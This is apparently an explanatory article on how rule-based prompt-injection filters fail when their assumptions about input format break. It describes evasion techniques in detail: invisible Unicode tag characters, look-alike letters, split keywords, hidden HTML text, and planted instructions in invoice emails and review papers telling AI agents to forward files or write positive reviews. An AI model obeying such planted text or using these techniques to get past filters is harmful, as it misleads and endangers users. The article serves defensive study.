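# Format assumptions in rule-based AI safeguards and how they fail

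## Rule-based safeguards and the formats they assume

A rule-based safeguard is a check on an AI system that people write as fixed conditions rather than train on examples. It may be a list of forbidden phrases, a pattern that matches phone numbers, a limit on file size, or a step that strips comments out of a web page before a model reads the page. Developers place these checks in front of a language model to catch harmful requests and hidden instructions, and behind it to catch leaked data and dangerous commands. The approach is older than language models; network monitors were already comparing traffic with lists of known attacks in the 1990s.

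The main alternative to rules is a learned detector, a model trained or prompted to judge whether an input is harmful or contains an injected instruction. *SoK* (2025), a survey of guardrails against jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its safety training), classes keyword lists and regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) as rule-based, and trained classifiers and large language models that act as judges as learned. Trained classifiers can pick up more complex patterns than rules can, so they tend to cope better with new attacks.

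*WAFFLED* (Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues, 2025), a study of web application firewalls (programs that inspect requests on their way to a website), describes a rule as having four parts: a field, an operator, a value and an action. For example, a rule might block any request in which a certain parameter contains a certain database command. Such a rule is easy to understand and does the same thing every time, but it works only if the firewall finds the right parameter and reads the same contents there as the website will. This is a format assumption, a belief about the structure of the input that must be true for the safeguard to work. Few rules come with their format assumptions written down, and when one fails, the input often passes as clean without an error message.

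### From bytes to action

Format assumptions matter a great deal for agents, which are programs in which a language model reads material, decides on a next step and calls tools such as a browser or an email client to carry it out. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop in six steps. The agent receives prompts from its developer and its user, may fetch documents from a database, may reason about a plan, generates a tool call, runs it, and adds the result to its context (the material the model works from). The loop then repeats, and each pass can bring in text written by a stranger.

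Suppose an agent that checks a company's invoices receives one as an email attachment, which arrives as a string of bytes. A program identifies the file type from the file's name, a label the sender declared or the first few bytes, and the identified type determines which parser runs next. The parser turns the bytes into a structure of pages, paragraphs, tables and images. The system then uses this structure to produce a view, a form in which a reader can take in the content. A web page has at least four views: the raw HTML, the extracted text, the accessibility tree (an outline that browsers build for screen readers) and a screenshot. The model might receive the invoice as extracted text, page images or both.

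The filter's position along this path varies between systems. It may scan the raw file, run its own parser, or check the text after extraction. According to *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of hidden instructions in PDF files, most defences against prompt injection act only after text has entered the pipeline. After the filter, the model reads its own view of the file and proposes an action, such as scheduling a payment.

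Prompt injection is text that someone places in the material an AI system reads so that the system treats it as an instruction. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, counts an injection as successful when the model obeys an instruction in its context and the agent then makes a tool call outside its plan, or corrupts a value that the plan uses. For example, an invoice could get the agent to email the customer list to a stranger, which would be a tool call outside the plan, or to record the wrong bank account, which would corrupt a value.

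The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the weakness to generative models combining the data channel and the instruction channel, so that anyone who controls a document the model reads can try to steer the model through it. The person harmed is often the user, who did nothing wrong. Conventional programs have separate interfaces for different kinds of input. An agent, according to Wang and colleagues, keeps everything in a single context and marks off the parts with textual separators, which the model processes as more text. Because the separators don't enforce the boundaries they mark, much of that enforcement is left to checks outside the model.

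One such check avoids the format problem almost entirely. In Dongol's design, a runtime monitor stands between the model and its tools and allows or denies each call. Dongol has a machine-checked proof about a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted content, permanently withdraws every tool an injection could use. An attacker who sees the content and order of outgoing messages then learns nothing through an injection that the same agent would not have disclosed without one. The proof covers injections that amount to a single tool call, and it assumes a model that obeys them on a schedule fixed in advance. Such a monitor reads only tool calls, whose format the agent's developer defines, so it makes no difference whether an invoice is a PDF or a photograph. However, an agent that has to reply to an email can no longer do so after reading it. Most deployed agents need to act on what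 they read, so most still rely on checks that inspect content.

### What a rule takes for granted

The assumptions behind content checks fall into three groups, and it helps to keep them apart because they call for different repairs.

A view assumption is an assumption about which form of the input the model will read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections found on real web pages, gave models the same page as plain text, HTML, the raw server response and a snapshot. Many of the injections were in hidden or non-visible HTML elements. A rule that checks only visible text will miss these injections, which is harmless if the agent also reads only visible text. If a developer later switches the agent to raw HTML, perhaps because it needs the links, the agent will read the injections and the unchanged rule will still miss them. Learned detectors also depend on the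 view. Of the attacks that one model detected in *BrowseSafe++* (2026), it flagged 18.49 per cent in only one of three text views.

A grammar assumption concerns the input's syntax, including which strings are valid, where one element ends and the next begins, and what happens when a closing mark is missing. A rule that removes HTML comments relies on one definition of where comments start and end, while the browser uses its own, which may differ. A parser mismatch occurs when two programs read the same bytes and arrive at different content or structure. Files that follow the standard closely tend not to cause mismatches, so testing on ordinary files can miss them for years.

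A location assumption is an assumption about where in the input harmful content can appear. Rules check only specified fields, so attackers can put harmful content in the others. A scanner written for the body of a document may skip the metadata, image descriptions, comments and file name, any of which the system may later paste into the model's context.

One of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, a web filter might parse HTML exactly as the browser does and search every element and attribute, but still miss an instruction that exists only as pixels in an image. An agent that browses by screenshot could read that instruction.

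A rule can also fail for a reason unrelated to format, when it reads the right text but the attacker has used words that are not on its list. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports 15,000 attacks meant to make a model reveal secrets. Input filters failed because no pattern list can cover every way of asking, but a fixed check of the model's output against the known secret values let nothing through. The output check worked because its list was short and complete, and because it read the same response the user would receive. A plain substring check still assumes that a leaked secret appears in its usual spelling. *AgentTrust* (2026) bases its design on a related distinction between threats to agents that a fixed rule can decide and those that need a learned judge.

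### The filter's reading and the model's reading

Let x be the raw input in bytes, F(x) the content that the filter extracts from x and checks, and M(x) the content that the model receives. The filter's verdict depends on F(x), but the agent's behaviour depends on M(x), so anything in M(x) that is not in F(x) goes unchecked. Improving the word list does not fix this, because the filter never compares the missing content with the list.

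In the invoice case, F(x) might be the text layer of the PDF and M(x) the text layer plus an image of each page. An instruction that appears only in the image is then in M(x) but not in F(x). A format assumption is the claim that F(x) covers M(x) for every x that will arrive. Developers usually have evidence that this claim holds for the files they tested.

The opposite surplus, content in F(x) that is missing from M(x), can make the filter raise an alarm over a comment that the model was never going to receive. It can also make a pattern rule miss a forbidden phrase. A pattern matches adjacent characters, so if F(x) has extra material in the middle of the phrase, the match fails even though every character of the phrase is present. A pattern rule therefore needs F(x) to have the same content as M(x) in the same order, not just to include everything in M(x).

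The designer can repair this in two ways. One is to move the check to the end of the pipeline, so that the filter reads M(x) itself. The other is to rebuild the input from F(x) in one standard form (normalisation), pass on only the rebuilt version, and reject any input that cannot be rebuilt. Moving the check works well when the model receives text, but it helps less with images because a text rule cannot read pixels. For images, the filter needs optical character recognition (OCR), software that recovers text from an image, and the OCR output is a new F(x) that may differ from what the model extracts from the image.

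### Network monitors and formal grammars

Security researchers encountered this problem long before language models needed safeguards. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, studied network intrusion detection systems, which copy passing traffic, reconstruct what the receiving computer will get, and search the result for strings that belong to known attacks. Data crosses a network in packets, which can arrive out of order, overlap, or break into smaller fragments on the way, and the receiver reassembles them. The detection system has to reassemble them separately, with no guarantee that its result will match the receiver's.

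Ptacek and Newsham named two ways to make a monitor's copy of a message differ from the receiver's. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver rejects, so the monitor's copy contains extra characters and the pattern no longer matches. In an evasion attack, the monitor rejects a packet that the receiver accepts, so the monitor's copy is missing part of the message. Evasion leaves content in M(x) that is absent from F(x), while insertion adds content to F(x) that breaks up a phrase. A lenient monitor is open to insertion, but making it stricter opens it to evasion.

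Sometimes no single setting is right for every receiver, because operating systems handle overlapping fragments differently. When two fragments overlapped and contained conflicting data, Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 kept the old data, while Linux and several other systems could overwrite it with the new. Without information about the receiver's operating system, a monitor cannot determine from the packets alone which data the receiver kept. Ptacek and Newsham called such cases ambiguous, meaning that a second source of information is needed to resolve them.

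The researchers tested four of the most popular intrusion detection products, using a request string from a known web-server attack. All four detected the string when it arrived normally. The researchers then sent it in fragments, in seven variations, testing three products on all seven and the fourth on six. No product detected the attack in any fragmented test. The result for NFR is especially relevant to anyone adding a parser to an existing filter. NFR could reassemble fragments, as a separate test confirmed, but it could not match patterns in a TCP stream that had arrived in fragments. These were 1998 products, some in early versions, and the researchers warned against reading the results as a score. Still, some of the flaws were so basic that ordinary traffic could trigger them, which suggested to the researchers that nobody had tested the products in any depth.

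*Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues, 2011; journal version 2013) gave the problem a theoretical basis. It treats the set of valid inputs to a program as a formal language, a set of strings defined by a grammar, and the parser as a machine that recognises that language. Its method, parse tree differential analysis, compares the structures that two implementations of one standard build from the same input. Each difference is a candidate vulnerability. The paper's example involves the certificates used to verify a website's identity. An attacker requests a certificate for a name with a null character in the middle. The issuing authority reads the whole name, which belongs to the attacker, and signs the certificate. A vulnerable browser treats the null character as the end of the string and reads only the part before it, which is the name of a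 well-known payment company.

The theory also limits what anyone can verify. Deterministic context-free grammars, which include those of several popular database engines, are simple enough that a procedure can decide whether two of them define the same language. For more powerful grammars the problem is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it correctly in every case. Sassaman and colleagues list HTML5 with CSS3, and PDF, among the formats for which even the validity of an input is undecidable. They add that regular expressions, in which rules are usually written, are too weak to validate structures that can nest to any depth. They also argue that a monitor meant to predict what a complex program will do with its input must be close to computationally equivalent to that program, and is therefore "hardly an improvement in the long run".

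That conclusion goes beyond what the theorem proves. Undecidability rules out a general method for comparing arbitrary parsers, but an engineer can still use the same parser in both places, or restrict the accepted format until two parsers can be shown to agree, which is close to what Sassaman and colleagues recommend. The theorem does explain why it is a poor plan to write a second PDF parser for the filter and then test it until it seems to match the first.

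Akhavani and colleagues recently measured how well web firewalls handle changes in format. They took attack strings simple enough for every firewall in the study to block, and used a program to alter only the structure around them (headers, delimiters and field names). They sent 373,670 requests through five firewalls to popular web frameworks, and counted a bypass only if the framework parsed the request and recovered the attack string. After removing redundant cases, they had 1,207 unique bypasses: 557 in JSON, 351 in multipart forms (the format used for file uploads) and 299 in XML. According to the results, Amazon's firewall had none, although the abstract lists it with the others.

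Some of these failures happened at the first step, identifying the content type. Some firewalls relied on a declared content type to apply their rules, but the framework parsed the body even without one. The study also found that most of the firewalls let through malformed requests they could not parse. If these had been counted as bypasses, they would have brought the total to more than half of all altered requests. Security engineers call this failing open. A content filter that fails open lets through a file it could not read, just as it lets through a file in which it found no pattern.

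They addressed this by normalising requests with a strict parser, generated from the published grammar for multipart forms, which rebuilt each request in standard form or refused it. Of 63 sampled bypasses, it refused 55 and rebuilt 8, and Cloudflare's firewall then blocked all 8. The tool covers only one of the three formats, and the test used attacks the researchers already knew, so it does not show that new attacks would fail. Together with the Amazon result, the test shows that a filter and an application can agree closely on a format with a fairly simple grammar. HTML and PDF are much harder, and *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) found that the text a model receives from a PDF may already differ from what the user sees.

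### Recall, false alarms and the mix of formats

Four numbers measure how well a safeguard performs, whether it is a rule or a learned detector. Recall is the share of harmful inputs it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

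Suppose a filter screens 1,000 documents, 100 of them harmful, and flags 80 of the harmful ones and 45 of the 900 harmless ones. Its recall is 0.80, its false-positive rate is 0.05, its precision is 80 out of 125, or 0.64, and its F1 is 0.71. If instead only 100 in 10,000 documents are harmful, the same filter has the same recall and false-positive rate, but it flags 495 harmless documents along with the 80 harmful ones, so precision drops to 0.14 and F1 to 0.24. Precision and F1 therefore carry over from a benchmark to a live system only if harmful inputs are about as common in both.

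Recall also depends on format. Overall recall is the average of the recall on each format, weighted by that format's share of the harmful inputs. For example, a hypothetical rule that works well on HTML, poorly on PDFs and not at all on images would have lower overall recall if the split of attacks across those three formats changed from 80/15/5 to 40/30/30.

| Format | Recall | Share at first | Contribution | Share later | Contribution |
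|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 0.9 | 80% | 0.720 | 40% | 0.360 |
| PDF | 0.3 | 15% | 0.045 | 30% | 0.090 |
| Image | 0.0 | 5% | 0.000 | 30% | 0.000 |
| Overall | | 100% | 0.765 | 100% | 0.450 |

The rule now misses 550 of every 1,000 attacks, up from 235, even though neither the rule nor its recall on any single format has changed. The increase came only from more of the traffic arriving as scans and attachments. A team that tracks only overall recall would see a sudden decline and might look for a new kind of attack.

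Format also affects false-positive rates, including those of learned detectors. In *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), stripping the markup from software README files cut one detector's false-positive rate on them from 24.6 to 5.6 per cent. Some benchmarks now test for format effects. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), for example, puts the same prompts into different wrappers such as JSON.

So far the mix of formats has shifted by accident. An adaptive attacker, one who revises an attack after seeing how the defence responds, will try to shift it on purpose and can often succeed. Akhavani and colleagues looked at password-reset forms on a small sample of well-known websites and found that more than nine in ten of those they tested accepted the same form in either of two encodings, so the sender can choose which to use. If an attacker facing the invented rule sends everything as an image, the rule's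 recall falls to zero.

The mix also determines how much a repair improves overall recall. Raising the rule's recall on PDFs from 0.3 to 0.8 adds 0.075 to overall recall under the first split and 0.15 under the second. Raising its recall on images from zero to 0.5 adds only 0.025 under the first split, so that repair would have been easy to put off. Under the second split it adds 0.15, as much as the PDF repair.

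## Keyword and pattern rules on plain text

Plain text is the simplest format for a safeguard to check because it has no markup, pages or pixels to interpret. A keyword rule searches it for a fixed string. A regular expression can match a looser pattern, such as "ignore" followed within a few words by "instructions", in any capitalisation. Filters usually combine many expressions into a pack. One example is prompt-shield, an open-source tool against prompt injection. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, its developer Munirathinam (2026) tested it on several public collections of attacks.

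### From a match to a verdict

A typical pack gives each pattern a severity label, because some phrases are much stronger evidence of an attack than others. prompt-shield groups its patterns into detectors, each for one kind of attack, such as overriding the model's instructions or extracting the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A detector that finds a match reports a confidence between 0 and 1. The tool takes the highest confidence, adds a bonus if other detectors also matched, and compares the total with a threshold, which was 0.7 in Munirathinam's tests.

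Suppose two detectors report 0.65 and 0.5, and the bonus for a second match is 0.1. Adding the bonus to the higher score gives 0.75, so the tool acts on the message, although neither match would have been enough alone. Munirathinam criticises this scoring rule for ignoring how reliable each detector has been and for counting related signals twice. If both detectors matched the same phrase, there is only one piece of evidence.

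A fixed threshold also lets an attacker send variations of a message until one scores just below it. An optional countermeasure in prompt-shield tracks how often messages from each source score just below the threshold, and lowers the threshold for sources with many near misses. In one test, ten messages from one source scored 0.65 and passed. The tool then blocked an eleventh message from that source that scored 0.63, but passed a message with the same score from a different source. An attacker who can switch to a new source therefore faces the original threshold again.

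### The same patterns on nine test sets

Munirathinam switched off the tool's learned classifier to measure the patterns alone. An input counted as flagged if the tool blocked or flagged it, or if the input's score reached 0.5. The flagged inputs may therefore include some that the tool would have let through at its threshold of 0.7.

| Test set | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
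|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (attacks on an email assistant) | 978 of 1,000 | none in the set |
| InjecAgent (attacks in tool results) | 1,796 of 2,108 | not measured |
| Synthetic business and technical documents | 24 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Attack templates from Liu and colleagues | 128 of 200 | 0 of 8 |
| Garak (a vulnerability scanner) | 3,294 of 5,968 | not measured |
| AgentDojo (tasks for agents with tools) | 17 of 35 | 11 of 97 |
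| AgentHarm (harmful tasks for agents) | 44 of 176 | 56 of 176 |
| deepset (mostly paraphrased attacks) | 1 of 60 | 0 of 56 |
| NotInject (harmless prompts with suspicious words) | none in the set | 3 of 339 |

Among the email and prompt collections, recall was highest on LLMail-Inject, at 97.8 per cent, and lowest on deepset, at 1.7 per cent. The rules were identical and both collections are text, but the attacks were worded differently, which accounts for the gap. Most attacks in LLMail-Inject contain explicit commands to drop the model's instructions, in phrases that the patterns target, while most in deepset express such commands in other words.

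The Liu, Garak and InjecAgent results, broken down by type of attack, support the same conclusion. The patterns caught about 92 per cent of attacks that openly overrode instructions and about 99 per cent of attempts to extract data, which often contain a web address or an account identifier. They caught only about 37 per cent of subtle injections, in which the planted instruction reads like an ordinary request. Munirathinam calls this a structural ceiling of 35 to 45 per cent for pattern matching. However, the ceiling comes from a single pack and averages very different cases, with recall on individual subtle attacks ranging from 11.7 to 75.4 per cent. The reasoning behind the ceiling is more convincing than the figure. If an injected request uses the same words as a legitimate one, a pattern broad enough to catch the first will also flag the second.

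### Four assumptions about text

A pattern for the word "funding" works only if each letter has the character code that the pattern's author expected and the letters are next to each other. The message must also be in a language that the pack covers, and the presence of the word, or of a longer phrase around it, must distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones.

The first three are format assumptions, and an attacker can break the first two without changing anything the recipient sees. A recipient is more likely to notice a change of language, but a message can also contain text the recipient doesn't see. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 with a large block of hidden text, including irrelevant comments in different languages, probably meant to confuse scanners that detect a message's language.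 A filter that picks one language for the whole message and loads only the matching patterns could load the wrong ones. Detecting the language of each passage separately, or running every language's patterns on every message, would avoid this but would require more computation and produce more accidental matches.

The fourth assumption is about meaning, and cleaning up the text will not make it true. This limits what the next step can achieve.

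### Normalisation, step by step

Unicode, the standard that lets computers represent text in different scripts, gives every character a number. A pattern matcher compares these numbers, so it can treat characters that look the same to a person as different. Normalising the text before matching brings the matcher's results closer to a person's reading.

**Compatibility forms.** Unicode assigns separate numbers to some stylistic variants of the same letter, such as the wide Latin letters used in Japanese typesetting and the bold and script letters used in mathematics. Joshua Berkowitz describes mailbox rules that use mathematical letters in keywords such as "secret", so that an audit searching for the ordinary spelling misses them. The standard procedure NFKC replaces such variants with ordinary letters. This fixes the problem for every character it covers, but it also removes distinctions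 that carry meaning. It turns 10² into 102 and merges a bold **x** with a plain x, although a formula may use one for a vector and the other for a number.

**Look-alike characters.** NFKC does not change the Cyrillic letter "а" into the Latin "a", because they are different letters that look the same. To catch a keyword with one foreign letter, a filter needs a separate table that maps each group of look-alikes to a single character. If the filter applies this table to all text, it damages text in other scripts. The Russian word "сор", meaning litter, becomes the English word "cop". In physics, the Greek ρ for density becomes the p for pressure.

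Checking for mixed scripts does less damage. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that each script has its own ranges of numbers, so software can tell which script a letter belongs to regardless of its appearance. A filter can then leave an entirely Russian word alone and examine a word that mixes Cyrillic with Latin. But some legitimate words also mix scripts. NFKC even creates one when it replaces the micro sign in the abbreviation for micrometre with the Greek letter mu, which then stands next to a Latin m.

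**Zero-width characters.** Some characters have no visible width or appear only in certain positions, such as the soft hyphen, which marks where a word may break at the end of a line. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes a phishing email that used soft hyphens to break up words in its subject line and text. Deleting these characters restores the words, but it also damages some legitimate text. Some Persian words need an invisible character to keep two letters from joining and are misspelled without it. Emoji made of several smaller ones, such as a family, split into separate emoji.

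Unicode's tag characters are an invisible copy of the basic Latin letters, digits and punctuation marks. According to AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*, they started as invisible markers for the language of a text. Their main legitimate use now is in the flag emoji for England, Scotland and Wales, each of which is a black flag followed by an invisible code for the country. A filter that deletes every tag character turns all three into plain black flags.

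Microsoft (2026) found spammers using tag characters in email. Its researchers had written a rule to find hidden instructions to AI systems. The rule matched about 21,000 messages on February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. Almost all of the increase came from finance-themed phishing emails, whose senders had put one invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding". The emails the researchers sampled contained no instructions to an AI system. The senders seem to have borrowed a method from AI security research to get past ordinary keyword filters, and they used it heavily for about three months, in up to 2.37 million messages a day.

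Following Microsoft's advice to "normalize before you match" would restore the broken keywords, but the campaign is weak evidence that broken keywords get phishing delivered. Layers of Microsoft's own filter that did not depend on the invisible characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99 per cent of the messages. ActiveCampaign, whose marketing platform the senders used, said its moderation system gave the same verdicts with and without the characters. A filter that used only keywords would have done worse.

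### Invisible instructions in invoice emails

The phishing campaign inserted tag characters into a visible word. In October 2026, attackers sent emails that used the same characters to write a whole instruction. The email security company Sublime Security observed these emails on October 22, and its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* lists an October 26 report on them. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) summarises the findings.

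To a person, the emails looked like ordinary invoice fraud. The senders posed as a founder or chief executive of the target company and mostly wrote to financial controllers. The emails contained an invoice for around $88,000 with a discount that would soon expire, and fake earlier replies made them look like part of an existing conversation. A hidden HTML element in the body also contained an instruction, written in tag characters, for any AI agent reading the mailbox to forward the email and its PDF to an accounts payable address at the company. Forwarding alone could be enough to put the invoice in a queue where staff expected to find real ones.

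Sublime Security tried the hidden text on several models. Some never mentioned it, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the email. At least some models could therefore read the characters, but Trent mentions no agent that forwarded an invoice.

Normalisation as many developers would implement it can fail on these emails. To avoid damaging formulas and foreign names, a developer might normalise a copy of the text, run the patterns on the copy, and give the model the original. This works for compatibility forms and look-alikes, because every letter in the original still has a counterpart in the copy. But if normalisation deletes tag characters, the filter checks only the harmless invoice text, while the model still receives the hidden instruction in the original.

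Translating the tag characters into ordinary letters would let a filter check the instruction against its patterns, but it would not help with the phishing emails, because the invisible character in "funding" translates to a space and the word stays broken. To catch both, a filter needs to check one copy with the characters deleted and another with them translated. It is simpler to delete them from the text the model receives, with an exception for the three flags. The exception should cover only the exact codes for those flags, since exempting all tag characters after a black flag would let other text through.

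One method in Microsoft's filter runs OCR on a picture of the message. This recovers "funding" as the recipient sees it, whatever characters lie between the letters, but it would miss the instruction in the invoice emails because that text was never visible.

### Keyword searches for hidden prompts in papers

Scientific papers offer a test of what happens when people rewrite an injection to avoid a keyword search. In June 2025, readers found instructions hidden in some preprints, addressed to any language model a reviewer might consult. One, in white text, told the model to write only a positive review. In *Publish to Perish*, Collu, Salviati and colleagues (2025) first tested whether this instruction worked. They took two papers rejected by a machine learning conference and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each, with and without the instruction. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out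 of 10 for one paper and stayed at 8 for the other, and every review still listed weaknesses. Two papers are a small sample, but in later tests too, the prompts that others had proposed had no effect or did worse than the researchers' own.

For their main experiments, Collu and colleagues wrote stronger instructions, each meant to make the model refuse to review the paper, leave a recognisable sign in the review, or recommend acceptance. They put these into 26 rejected papers and used four review requests based on a survey of researchers. The instructions generally worked on two OpenAI models. They also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, but how well depended heavily on how the instruction was marked up. The whole study produced about 9,000 reviews.

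The researchers then tried to hide the instructions from keyword searches by using look-alike letters, splitting the keywords, or translating the text into another language. With the first two methods, the instructions still worked on the models and were hard to find by searching. Readers can test this on a figure in the paper, where a search finds one phrase but misses another because two of its letters are Cyrillic. Translation was much less successful because the models did not respond to the translated instructions as intended. Models have improved since 2025, so this result is not a safe reason to filter only English text.

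A language model can evidently read a word that contains a foreign letter or a break in the middle, but an exact search cannot match it. These disguises violate the assumptions that letters are encoded as expected and that words are unbroken, though normalisation can repair many such cases. The experiment also casts doubt on counts of hidden prompts based on keyword searches. Those searches find undisguised instructions, and the best-known example of these barely affected the reviews.

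### Synonyms and adaptive attackers

Even after normalisation, the patterns depend on the attacker's choice of words. Munirathinam tried to reduce this dependence with the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which is used in biology to find similar stretches in two genetic or protein sequences. The detector compares a message with stored attack phrases word by word. An identical word adds 3 points, a synonym from a hand-written table adds 2, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts 1.

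An exact copy of a stored four-word phrase scores 12, and a version that replaces all four words with listed synonyms scores 8. A version that keeps two of the words, replaces the other two with listed synonyms and has two extra words in between also scores 8 (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 − 1 − 1). If the tool divides the score by the maximum, both altered versions get 0.67, which is above the detector's threshold of 0.6. A regular expression for the original phrase would probably miss them.

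With this detector, prompt-shield caught 14 of the 60 deepset attacks instead of one, and still flagged none of the harmless prompts in that set. But when Munirathinam rewrote 20 attacks, 19 of which the detector had caught, using synonyms missing from the table, it caught none of the rewritten versions. Since the table is public, any attacker could do the same, and if the new synonyms were added, attackers could switch to others.

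Other rules can still catch an attack that gets past one detector. In another test, Munirathinam planted paraphrased instructions in 30 of 50 generated business documents. With the learned classifier off, the remaining detectors caught 22 of the 30. They caught every attempt to steal data or misuse a tool, but only half of the instruction overrides and a sixth of the attempts to extract the system prompt. The reported F1 of 0.815 implies two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents, a high rate for a filter on business mail.

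### False alarms on text about attacks

A pattern matches a phrase whether the writer is giving an order or quoting one. *Publish to Perish* prints one of the hidden instructions from the preprints in full, so a filter that searches papers for that instruction will flag it, even though the paper is about how to study the problem. Filters can wrongly flag security newsletters, training material and bug reports for the same reason. Ignoring text in quotation marks would fix these cases, but attackers could then avoid the filter by putting their own instructions in quotation marks.

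Single suspicious words caused few false alarms. The prompt-shield patterns flagged only 3 of the 339 harmless prompts in NotInject (0.9 per cent), even though those prompts were chosen to include the vocabulary of attacks. Most patterns need a combination of words, which harmless prompts rarely contain. The synonym table made the combinations easier to match, and false alarms rose to 13 (3.8 per cent). For example, the harmless request "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration" was flagged because the table groups "show" with "reveal".

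The patterns did much worse on AgentHarm, flagging 32 per cent of the harmless tasks and 25 per cent of the harmful ones. Munirathinam points out that this benchmark measures harmful tasks rather than injections. Still, agents receive ordinary administrative requests, and patterns that pair an action verb with an administrative noun will flag many of them. A developer who puts such a filter in front of an agent should measure false alarms on that agent's traffic.

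### Where pattern rules still do well

Pattern rules are fast enough to run on every input. Munirathinam's script scanned 2,019 inputs under four configurations in about four minutes, or around 30 milliseconds per scan on ordinary hardware, even though half the scans included the slower alignment detector. The regex results are also exactly reproducible, whereas the output of the tool's learned classifier varied between runs and between machines.

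Keyword and pattern rules also resist padding with harmless text, which can fool learned filters. Sublime Security describes phishing emails padded with hidden text from a real newsletter, which the attackers had copied because spam filters were known to accept it. If a learned filter scores the message as a whole, enough harmless text may change how it classifies the message. A pattern rule needs only one match, and the added text doesn't remove that match.

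For known wording, the results above are hard to improve on. The rules caught nearly all of the open overrides and data theft attempts, and they raised no false alarms on several of the harmless sets. When a rule goes wrong, a person can usually find out why. The first version of Microsoft's rule for tag characters kept flagging a small number of legitimate emails. The researchers found that these emails all contained the flag of England, Scotland or Wales, and excluded those flags. Most of the remaining matches before the phishing campaign came from email gateways, mailbox providers and researchers who were forwarding or testing messages that contained tag characters.

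## Hidden-content rules for web pages

An attacker can write an instruction on a web page in ordinary letters and use the page's styling to hide it from visitors. Developers respond with hidden-content rules, which check the page before a model reads it and delete text that a visitor would not see. How well such a rule works depends on which form of the page the model reads.

### One page in six forms

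A server answers a request with headers (technical information that browsers never display) followed by the raw HTML. The HTML contains the page's text along with tags, comments, and links to stylesheets and scripts. A browser parses it into a document tree, in which every element, comment and stretch of text is a separate node. Scripts can add or change nodes during and after loading. The browser then works out each element's size, colour and position and draws the page, which is what people see and what a screenshot records.

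Software that prepares web pages for AI systems often doesn't render them. A text extractor keeps only the text nodes. A converter to Markdown, a notation that marks headings and lists with plain symbols, also keeps some structure and usually the alt text of images (written descriptions for people who can't see them). The browser builds the accessibility tree using the page's styles, so the tree leaves out elements that the styles switch off. But it includes ARIA labels, which tell a screen reader what a button does when the button shows only an icon.

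The table shows what typical tools keep when the extractor and the Markdown converter work from the raw HTML and ignore styles.

| Content | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Markdown | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | kept | dropped | dropped | dropped | dropped |
| Undisplayed text | kept | kept | kept | dropped | dropped |
| Transparent or background-coloured text | kept | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
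| Off-screen text | kept | kept | kept | kept | dropped |
| Alt text | kept | dropped | usually kept | kept | dropped |
| ARIA label | kept | dropped | dropped | kept | dropped |
| Visible text added by a script | only as code | dropped | dropped | kept | kept |

A developer can also extract text inside the browser, where the standard innerText property leaves out undisplayed text but keeps transparent and off-screen text. Two agents that both read "plain text" may therefore need different rules if they extract it differently.

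### Saxton's page about bin collections

In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested what text extraction does to planted instructions. That September, Saxton published a fake council page about bin collections that advertised a £52 subscription and contained six instructions for any AI assistant that read it. Five were hidden from visitors: in a comment, an undisplayed block, white text on a white background, an image's alt text, and a one-pixel element. The sixth was in a visible note. Among other things, the instructions told the assistant to run a command, email configuration files to an outside address, and say that the subscription was free.

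Extraction removed the comment and the alt text. The other four instructions reached the model as ordinary page text, in the same form as the collection days. Extraction had also removed the styling, which was the evidence that three of them were hidden.

Saxton then asked about the bins from a phone, through a run set up like a scheduled job, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files, create tasks and send email. Each time the model gave the correct price and days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text, and followed none of them. Saxton checked for new files, tasks, emails and agents, and found none.

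This was one page and one home system, and the next page will use different wording, so Saxton does not rely on the model's refusal. Once an agent has read a page, a separate program, much like the monitor in Dongol's proof, blocks every tool call that writes, sends or runs something.

A larger experiment in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* suggests that models are more likely to obey an injection when the page loses its styling and structure. The researchers took 100 injections from real pages and asked 13 models to summarise the pages in four forms. The models followed the injection in 3.9 per cent of runs on plain text, 1.1 per cent on HTML, 1.1 per cent on a structured snapshot from a browser, and 0.2 per cent on the raw response with its headers. The HTML and raw-response figures understate the risk because more than a fifth of those runs failed, mostly on pages too long for the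 model. The snapshot is a fairer comparison, since only 3.5 per cent of its runs had errors. Plain text had the highest rate even though some of the injections probably never reached the models in that form, because extraction drops comments and headers.

### What the usual rules rely on

The simplest rule removes comments. It needs no information about styling and matters only when the agent reads HTML or Markdown source. It covers just one of the places whose contents browsers don't display. Of the 15,387 injections in the same study, 675 were in comments, 1,996 were in structured data (machine-readable facts about the page, meant for search engines), and 7,887 were in the response headers. Rules for cleaning HTML can't remove instructions from the headers, which are not part of the HTML. Most agents never receive the headers, but a coding agent that fetches a page with a command-line tool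 might.

Another common rule removes undisplayed elements. A developer can write it as a search for a style setting on the element itself, but the setting may instead come from a stylesheet in another file, a surrounding element or a script, or it may apply only at certain window widths. To detect these cases, a program has to load the stylesheets and compute the element's final style, as a browser does. Even a perfect version of this rule would have limited reach. The study found 2,703 injections in HTML elements hidden by the page's styling, but only 281 used the display or visibility settings.

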